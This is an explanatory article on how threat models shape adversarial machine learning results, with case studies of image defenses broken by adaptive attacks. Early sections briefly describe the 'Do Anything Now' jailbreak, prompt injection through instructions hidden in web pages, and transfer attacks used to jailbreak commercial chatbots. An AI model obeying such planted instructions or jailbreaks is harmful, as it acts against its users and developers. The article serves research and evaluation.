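# How threat models in adversarial machine learning papers shape conclusions about deployed AI safety

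## What a threat model specifies and how it enters a robustness result

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data, and of defenses against them. Damaging an AI product with a stolen administrator's password is a matter for ordinary computer security. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to mid-2024.

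An attacker can alter the input, as researchers did when they put black and white stickers on road signs so that an image classifier misread them. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. For example, publishers of large training sets sometimes hand out a list of web addresses instead of the pictures. Someone who buys a few of the listed domains can put new content there, and anyone who downloads the set later trains on it. A user can also write a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. One well-known jailbreak tells a chatbot to play a character called "Do Anything Now", who ignores the developer's restrictions.

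These attacks have different requirements. The sticker maker needs to reach the sign and benefits from knowing the classifier. The buyer of domains needs money and has to act before training starts, while the jailbreaker needs only an account. A 90% attack success rate is therefore close to useless without a description of the attacker. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that, for robots and vehicles, attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Vassilev and colleagues add that results from different papers are routinely incomparable because the papers rest on different assumptions and methods.

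A threat model is a statement of those assumptions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits can always win, for instance by editing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior).

### Goal, powers and budget

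A threat model first specifies the attacker's goal. Causing one particular wrong label is harder than causing any wrong label, so an attack paper is more convincing when it achieves the former, and a defense paper when it prevents the latter. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. A malware filter fails when it classifies a malicious program as harmless, and few people care about tricking it into flagging a harmless program.

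Attack goals have become difficult to state for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "harmful" output has no formal definition, so researchers commonly use a second language model to judge whether an attack worked. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals judged to have been met, so it depends on the judging rule as well as the attack.

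An attack that fools a model (model-level success) may also fail to cause the harmful outcome in the product around it (system-level success). In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users at Microsoft, with full access to their workings. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so improving each model separately would not have fixed them.

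An attacker's powers are what the attacker can control or do. The NIST taxonomy lists control over the training data, the model's parameters, its inputs during use and its source code, along with the ability to send it queries. For generative AI, it adds control over outside resources, such as web pages that the model reads while working. Prompt injection depends on this last power, because the attacker hides instructions in that content to make the AI system act against its user's wishes.

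The budget limits how far an attacker may use those powers. It can cap the size of a change, the number of queries, computing time, the share of poisoned data, or money. Research on images long used a simple limit that let each pixel value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando and colleagues explain why language models have no comparable limit. Image researchers had to keep the altered image close to the original, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the right answer and so isn't an attack. A harmful answer from a chatbot is harmful whatever the user typed, so researchers let the attacker type anything, and some papers also let the attacker retrain the model.

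### What the attacker knows and what the defender hides

White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box covers everything between. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complained that authors used these words for slightly different things, and listed what a defender might actually reveal or hold back:

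- the model's architecture and its weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any randomness the system uses when it runs, either the values themselves or only the distribution they come from;
- where the weights are secret, whether the attacker may send queries, and whether the replies contain detailed scores or just the top label.

They would grant every attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

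Black-box access limits attackers less than the name suggests. They can use the model's replies to estimate which small changes push it toward an error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also use a transfer attack, in which they train or download a substitute model, build the attack on it with white-box access, and then try it on the real target. This often works, even when the two models have different architectures and training data. Researchers have used text developed on models with public weights to jailbreak commercial chatbots that they could reach only through an interface.

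The access a paper assumes depends a good deal on what it studies. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common setting for robustness tests, since it allows the strongest attacks. White-box access is less common in work on AI agents (models that take actions with software tools). Of 77 attack papers that stated the attacker's access, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 51.9% assumed black-box access, 27.3% no access to the model at all, and 20.8% white-box or gray-box access. These percentages count papers, so they are weak evidence about attackers. Papers on backdoors (hidden behavior that a chosen trigger in the input switches on) assume access to training because the attacker has to plant the trigger there.

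The field borrows a rule from cryptography about what a defender may keep secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. For machine learning, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, even when the weights are hidden. A defense may still keep some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues ask that they be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. An attacker can extract a fixed random vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so that secret fails. The weights of a large model also do poorly, since replacing them means training again.

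### From assumptions to a number

Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness as a worst-case loss:

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here x is an ordinary input, y its correct label and f the model. L measures how wrong the model's output is, D measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the budget. The attacker picks the altered input x′ within the budget that makes L largest, and the result is the average of these maximum values over many inputs. The threat model determines the set of altered inputs over which the maximum is taken, so enlarging that set can never improve the result for the defender.

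Researchers can rarely compute that maximum exactly, so they run attacks and report the worst damage they managed to cause. The accuracy they measure is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weaker search gives a higher accuracy even when the stated assumptions are the same. How researchers combine results from several attacks also matters. If one attack breaks the first 50 of 100 images and a second breaks the other 50, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both breaks every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image before averaging.

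They also recommend a final test with an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and constrained only by the threat model. A static test instead uses a fixed set of attacks prepared before the defense existed or without regard to it. White-box access does not by itself make a test adaptive. For example, *Omni* (2020), a paper proposing a defense for image classifiers, assumes an attacker with inside knowledge of the target model but explicitly excludes attacks designed against the defense. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. They reached this view after seeing attackers break one published image defense after another by taking the defense into account.

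### The strongest attacker and the likely attacker

Researchers have good reasons for testing the strongest attacker the threat model allows. One working attack is enough to defeat a defense, so a defender has to show that none exists. A defense that holds against every attacker who has the weights will also hold against those without them, but the reverse does not follow. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails on one random input in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random tests. An attacker deliberately looking for that failure may find it quickly.

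People responsible for a product often start with its likely attackers. Evtimov and colleagues want designers to work out who might abuse the system, with what means and for what gain. They use the concept of a work factor, from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers. Perfect security is usually out of reach, so the defender tries to make an attack take more effort or money than it is worth. An attacker can swap an image file sent to a cloud service for free, but needs a projector or a specially made object to fool a camera. In the systems they examined, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component thoroughly, so they suggest that a system stop answering after several bad inputs.

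The two approaches treat attacker effort differently because they answer different questions. Athalye and colleagues write that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. For Evtimov and colleagues, the main goal is to raise the attacker's effort. A worst-case test checks whether a damaging input exists within the limits, however long it takes to find. A risk assessment estimates how much harm the likely attackers will do. For each kind of attacker, one multiplies the chance that they try, the chance that they succeed and the damage if they do, then adds up the results. A few thousand dollars per attempt might change that total, but nine extra seconds of computing would hardly affect it.

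If the likely attackers all stay within the limits of the threat model, none of them can do better than the worst case, so a good worst-case result also suggests that the risk is low. A bad result leaves the risk uncertain, since perhaps nobody will attack. Carlini and colleagues, although they insist on strong attacks, concede that the much-studied attacker of road signs may have little financial motive. They also accept that when attacks are improbable and errors do little harm, a defense may not be worth any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

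The inference fails when likely attackers ignore the limits. Evtimov and colleagues think this is usual for image systems, because most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to pixels and do not have to keep their changes tiny. Evidence from real phishing pages, where attackers crop or blur images, fits that view.

### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose an attack on a chatbot works 1% of the time per try. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63%. In general, with success probability p per try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone could truthfully report either that the chatbot resists 99% of attacks or that an attacker gets through 63% of the time, depending on the attacker's budget, which here is the number of tries. The attacker's chance of success passes 50%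 with 69 tries and 95% with 299. Locking the attacker out after five tries limits it to 4.9%.

The formula assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Real attackers can do worse or better than it predicts. If the 1% arises because one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, an attacker who needs an answer to one specific request still has a 1% chance after any number of tries. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more than 63% of the time. The single-try rate does not show which case applies, so that has to be measured separately.

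### Attackers assumed too weak or too strong

A test can make a system look safer than it is if the test's attacker is weaker than the real ones, or more dangerous than it is if the attacker is stronger. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates white-box access with open-source models, insiders and leaks, and calls black-box access the most realistic assumption for commercial products. A company that tests a model only through its public interface and then publishes the weights has therefore tested against too weak an attacker. A reader who treats a white-box success rate as the risk to users of a closed product may be overestimating that risk, though transfer attacks narrow the gap between white-box and black-box attackers.

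Some results hold even when the assumed attacker strength is wrong. If a weak attacker can break a system, stronger ones can too, but a weak attacker's failure shows very little. A strong attacker's failure is more informative than its success, provided the attempt was serious.

A threat model can also overstate some of an attacker's abilities while understating others. The standard attacker in image research has the complete weights, which users of a commercial service normally lack. But this attacker may change each pixel only slightly, a limit that no real attacker has to follow. The mismatch may also be in the kind of attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most attack research deals with altered inputs, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

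## Image classifiers and the small-perturbation limit

Most research on attacking image classifiers uses the same threat model. The attacker receives a random test-set picture, may change every pixel value slightly, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the result. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, the usual limit on each change is 8/255 of the full pixel range.

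### What 8/255 permits

A digital picture stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets each number change by up to 8 steps on the original scale. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11. A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it contains 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Most of them have 17 possible values, which allows around 10³⁷⁸⁰ different pictures.

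A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. If δ is the list of changes, its maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single change, ignoring the sign. Other norms set different limits. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily and leave the rest alone. Under the maximum norm, the attacker's problem is:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

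*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error in predicting the picture's correct label, which gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase that error. They move every value a small step in that direction, bring any value more than 8/255 from the original back within that limit, and repeat.

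Adversarial training turns this attack into a defense. Before each update of the model's weights θ, the training program attacks the training pictures, and then it adjusts the weights to label the altered pictures correctly:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 ]

CIFAR-10 researchers commonly use ten attack steps, which by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate makes each update nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

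### Why researchers adopted the limit

The research began with a surprising finding about neural networks rather than a security concern. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed that a change too small to see could make a good classifier mislabel a picture. A follow-up paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed measuring the error rate for changes within a fixed norm bound. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues including Goodfellow, describes this as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, proposed in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

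The limit makes models easy to evaluate. If nobody can see a change, the correct label can't have changed, so researchers can test a model on any number of altered pictures without asking people to label them. They can also use gradients to find damaging changes quickly. When two papers use the same pictures and the same limit, readers can compare their results directly. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks have broadly settled on three norms, even though researchers dispute whether these mean much outside images, or even for images.

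### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues had no quarrel with the toy problem as basic research. They objected to papers that presented solutions to it as improvements in security. A paper of that kind, they argue, should describe an attacker whom some real system faces. Well over fifty recent defense papers assumed an attacker who starts from a random picture and may change it only within a norm. The nearest real counterpart would be someone whose altered picture has to look identical to the original, so they went looking for such a person. They sorted attackers by what each must preserve:

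| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | None found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An ordinary appearance | Entering a building in disguise, past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Some message or function | Email spam, malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

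In several of these cases, a less noticeable attack would help, for instance because it might go undetected for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can start from a different picture or make a visible change. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the frame, because viewers will tolerate it.

Their next premise is that the norm is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left is a change few people would notice, but for most pictures it is large under any of the usual norms. Bartoldson and colleagues later found errors in the opposite direction. They attacked their best CIFAR-10 model within the 8/255 limit, then three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 test pictures that the model got wrong. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. Some now showed a different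 animal or object, so the classifier's answer was arguably correct. The study was small and used very coarse pictures, but it undermines the assumption that a change within the limit never alters the right answer.

The last premise concerns ordinary mistakes, since an attacker who starts with a random picture can submit it unaltered and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and many defenses make it more likely to work because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Goodfellow dissented from this part in the paper itself, arguing that the total number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He also argued that designers should weigh accuracy on unaltered pictures against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect an attacker to be present.

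### A stop sign and a banned picture

Defense papers often cited an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognize it. That attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle, which is hard to achieve with a subtle alteration. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some over. An attacker who alters the sign also can't directly control the pixel values that the car's camera records. A classifier's accuracy under pixel changes of up to 8/255 is therefore very weak evidence of safety at the intersection, even if stickers can fool real cars.

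The small-perturbation limit is easier to justify when an attacker is trying to get a banned picture past a filter. Suppose someone wants to post a compromising photograph of another person on a website that automatically filters such pictures. The attacker can set every pixel in the file, so they can make tiny changes, but they can also make much larger ones because only the person has to remain recognizable.

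Gilmer and colleagues tried two larger changes on a model that stood in for the filter. It was the best defended classifier at the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and nobody had broken it within its limit of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. When they altered only the background around each digit, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, without using the model's weights, and typically needed six queries to find an error. A filter for photographs might cope better with lines, but the experiment shows that a model can be robust within its limit and still fail on much larger changes that leave the digit readable. Raising the limit would not have helped against the background changes, because a limit wide enough to cover them would also have let an attacker turn one digit into another.

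### Is resistance to small changes necessary?

Defenders of the limit can reply that the person uploading a photograph can make tiny changes to it, so a filter that fails on them fails against that person, even if it withstands other changes. Resistance to small changes would then be necessary for robustness, although not sufficient. Bartoldson and colleagues also favor continuing to work on the problem, because if nobody can secure a classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, securing much larger models may be impractical or impossible.

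The reply is sound if the goal is a classifier that no uploader can ever fool, but a product may need less. The website can suspend an account after one blocked upload, which makes it hard to search by trial and error for a change that fools the filter, though a transfer attack needs fewer tries. It can also let users report what the filter misses. If cropping already gets the photograph through, making the filter resist tiny changes doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of success, and the filter may make more mistakes on innocent pictures.

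Small changes become more important once the site has blocked easier attacks, or when the classifier runs on the attacker's own device, where they can study and test it without limit. Ad blocking comes close to this. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) cites advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers. These advertisers have a reason to keep the changes modest, since customers still have to find the ad attractive, but no reason to stop at 8/255. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini also named ad blocking, content filtering and malware detection as real systems worth studying.

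### Accuracy under the limit

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, an ordinary classifier labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Under attack, an adversarially trained model from 2018 reaches 44.04%, and the leader, Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model, reaches 73.71%. Another model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

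Progress on the leaderboard has stopped, at least for now. As of April 2026, its newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024. Researchers still use the test, so the lack of new entries doesn't show that the field has abandoned the problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, reports 50.45% accuracy at the same limit for a small network, using a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. The lack of new entries also doesn't show that 74% is a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from many training runs that accuracy would level off near 90%, about what they estimated for people. Reaching that level with existing methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

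Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The best model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gets 42.66% on RobustBench. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers usually halve the perturbation limit to 4/255. Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench* that the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard average 46.69%.

Bunzel also found that, on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, defended models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The leading defended model does better than most, with 93.68% accuracy, but the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%.

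Goodfellow's suggestion makes it possible to compare this cost with the benefit. Suppose that a share p of all pictures come from attackers who stay within 8/255 and always fool the ordinary classifier. The defended model then makes fewer mistakes overall if

93.68(1 − p) + 73.71p > 99.50(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 7.3%. A website where one upload in a thousand is an attack would make more mistakes with the defended model. It might still prefer that model if a missed attack did far more harm than an ordinary mistake. The calculation also gives the defense every advantage, since it assumes that attackers obey the limit.

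### Changes the training left out

Kang and colleagues tested whether training classifiers against small pixel changes also protects them from other attacks. They trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, some of them against small pixel changes, and attacked them in six other ways, including fog and snow placed to do the most damage, warping, and changes to the data in a compressed JPEG file. On their scale, a score of 100 roughly means that a model does as well as one trained against that attack. An ordinary model scored 7.3 against small pixel changes and averaged 14.0 against the six other attacks. A model trained against pixel changes of up to 8 steps scored 82.6 and 42.2.

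Kang and colleagues concluded that such defenses provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh, given that the average tripled. Their results at higher limits are more worrying. Training at a limit of 32 steps raised the score on small pixel changes to 88.1 but lowered the average on the other attacks to 31.8, so a researcher who looked only at the standard test would have chosen a model that was worse on average against the others. These networks date from 2019, but newer work shows a similar gap. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, tested leading RobustBench models under several norms and found that their worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below their average.

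An attacker can also generate an image from scratch instead of altering an existing one. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Each of the four models in the study matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they may seem, because the two models always disagreed and people chose between their labels, so the average had to be 50%.

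A fairer test used 17 other robust models, none of which had been used to make the pictures. Their classifications matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore often misclassify pictures made to fool a different robust model, even though most people can tell what the pictures show.

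## Image defenses that failed when attackers took the defense into account

The reported accuracy of a defended classifier can be far too high even if every attacker keeps to the stated limit. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, a major machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against white-box attackers, without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense made standard attacks fail while the classifier stayed easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model in each original paper.

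### How a defense can disable an attack without making the model robust

Projected gradient descent fails without a useful gradient. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the classifier. Both 0.52 and 0.521 become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A defender who runs only this attack will measure almost the same accuracy as on unaltered pictures.

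The classifier is still easy to fool when pixel values are rounded to the nearest 0.1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.031, can raise 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the picture's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker can push about 63% of them to a neighboring level. Each of those values then reaches the classifier 0.1 higher or lower than it would have without the attack, a change about three times the limit.

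The attacker only has to find out which values to push. Athalye and colleagues introduced a method for this called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker first runs the picture through the whole defense, including the rounding. Then, to compute the gradient, they pretend that the rounding step returns its input unchanged. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the approximation is

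gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough to produce a successful attack over many steps.

Randomness can also make gradients useless. One of the nine defenses resized each picture at random and padded it with a random border, so a gradient computed for one version was a poor guide to the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random versions at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. Keeping the random numbers secret gave the classifier no protection against it. The paper that proposed the defense had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible.

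Other defenses pass the picture through a long chain of computations, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to replace each picture with a similar but more typical one. The paper described attacking the whole system as impractical, but Athalye and colleagues did it with BPDA.

The new attacks in this table all changed pixel values by at most 0.031:

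| Defense | Accuracy its authors reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combining it with adversarial training made the classifier less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training, which was too weak to prepare the model for a stronger one.

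The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defense's accuracy below the claimed level. The adversarially trained model from 2018 on RobustBench is still partly robust after years of better attacks.

### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can often detect obfuscated gradients without knowing how to get around them. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

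- An attack that takes one step works better than one that takes many. The longer attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- The attack falls short of 100% success when there is no limit on the size of the change.
- Random changes cause errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
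- A much higher limit does not make the attack much more successful.

"Thermometer Encoding" itself reported one of these signs. A white-box attack left its adversarially trained model with 80% accuracy, but adversarial images built on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%.

Another check lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Every value is within 0.5 of the midpoint, so the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain gray square, and no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack missed changes that would have fooled the classifier. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing one, because a flawed attack can still pass them all.

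### Thirteen more defenses

By 2020, most researchers proposing new image defenses were testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Three of the papers contained no adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues credit nearly all the others with one. They got around all thirteen defenses using only known techniques.

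Some of the original attacks had stopped too early. One defense, which combined several models trained to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% after ten-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0%, and most of the drop required no special insight into the defense. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, taking 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per picture left 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original, left 5%, and repeating it left 0%.

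Other attacks pursued the wrong objective. One defense had a classifier and ten detectors, one for each class. After the classifier named a class, the detector for that class could reject the picture, so an attacker had to fool only that detector. The original attack raised detector scores whether or not they belonged to the named class, which wasted part of the change allowed to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed at one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. They had initially expected this defense to hold, because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

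Mixup Inference, another randomized defense, blends each incoming picture with others chosen at random. The original evaluation used several attacks that ignored the blending, then averaged the resulting pictures, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and averaged over it at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% of the underlying model without the defense.

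ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and fills them in again. Its original evaluation used BPDA, a technique from the 2018 attacks, but didn't average over the random deletions. Averaging over 40 of them reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. An attack adapted to one defense is no longer adaptive when someone runs it unchanged against another, and Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of reuse common.

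An adaptive attack may fail because the defense is strong or because the people testing it didn't search well enough. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Defenders also have an incentive not to break their own defense, since a failed attack gives them a result to publish and a successful one may take it away.

A reader therefore has to judge how good the attack was. It should be aimed at exactly what an attacker needs, and more steps or attempts should barely change the result. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps against the ten detectors and made ten attempts per picture, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. They took this small change, along with the simplicity of both the defense and their attack, as reasons to think their measured accuracy was close to the true figure.

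The thirteen cases do not give a failure rate for all defenses, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, although they reported every defense they selected. Nicholas Carlini also worked on both the 2018 and the 2020 studies, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. But for twelve of the thirteen defenses, the original researchers confirmed the results, and others have found similar problems. Talluri describes a 2020 study in which the creators of AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind RobustBench, retested more than 50 defended models. They measured lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Researchers have since found the same pattern in defenses for language models.

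### Sabre

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a filter that removes noise from an input before it reaches a classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the Sabre paper in 2024. That paper reported that the best attacks succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense.

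A correct test could not have produced some of the reported figures. Accuracy was about 92.66% when the limit on the change to each pixel was 0.5, which is enough for an attacker to turn every picture the same gray. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under a 20-step attack.

Carlini traced the problem to the evaluation code's use of BPDA. BPDA helps when a filter has no useful gradient, but Sabre's filter already had one, so the approximation replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line and reran the original evaluation. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5%, and it reached 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0% at the original limit.

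Sabre's authors accepted this result and released three more versions of the code, which Carlini attacked in turn:

- The second version rounded pixel values, a step missing from the paper. The authors said that it had always been part of the defense but was too minor to describe. They had tried to give the rounding a usable gradient, but an error made it point away from successful attacks. Carlini inserted BPDA and reached 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, using a model trained with the authors' code because they had not supplied their own.
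- The third version rounded in a way that made the gradient zero, and it appeared to be 90% accurate under attack. Carlini left out the rounding while building the attack, restored it for the final test and measured 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding, and the standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step and reduced accuracy to 4%. The authors did not confirm this last result.

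In a written reply to Carlini's criticisms of the original evaluation, the authors explained that Sabre filters noisier inputs more heavily. An attacked recording could therefore come out cleaner than an ordinary one. This may explain how a particular attack raised accuracy, but it doesn't support the claim of robustness. An attacker can always leave the input unaltered, so worst-case accuracy can't be higher than accuracy without an attack.

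They agreed that damaging changes exist in theory within the 0.5 limit but replied that an attack method might not find them. Robustness within a limit means that no such changes exist, so they were replacing the original claim with a weaker one about particular attacks.

They also excluded gradient-free attacks from their threat model. Carlini objected that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. Their threat model gave the attacker full access to the classifier but ruled out some ways of using that access, a restriction no real attacker has a reason to respect.

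### What counts as an adaptive attack?

The Sabre paper said its defense was almost as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones, but its developers had designed no attack specifically against the defense. They explained that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the most effective attack for each input, possibly from several options. They had used AutoAttack, which chooses from a fixed set of attacks. Carlini used the term in the field's usual sense, to mean an attack designed against a specific defense.

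Athalye and colleagues did not offer their advice to take the best attack for each picture as a definition of adaptive attacks. The confusion is understandable, since they give that advice while discussing adaptive attacks.

Sabre's first version would have failed a correct test under either definition. The attack that reduced its accuracy below 5% was the paper's own standard attack with a coding error fixed. That error, much more than the disagreement over the definition, explains why the original evaluation missed the weakness.

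The third version's gradient was zero, so an evaluator could run any number of gradient-based attacks, choose the best result for every picture and still measure high accuracy. A method that did not use gradients might have exposed the weakness, but the authors had ruled such methods out. Carlini exposed it by reading the code and removing the line that caused the problem. This is an adaptive attack in the usual sense, but the authors' definition would not have required anyone to try it.

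The usual definition of an adaptive attack covers the attacker's knowledge and intention but not their skill. Most of the tests that Tramèr and colleagues examined met this definition and still missed successful attacks. A fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, at least lets different researchers measure defenses in the same way. But of four defenses tested both ways, AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be run directly on defenses that reject suspicious inputs. Its creators regard it as a complement to adaptive attacks, which seems right, because it gives a comparable upper bound on accuracy that a specially designed attack can then lower.

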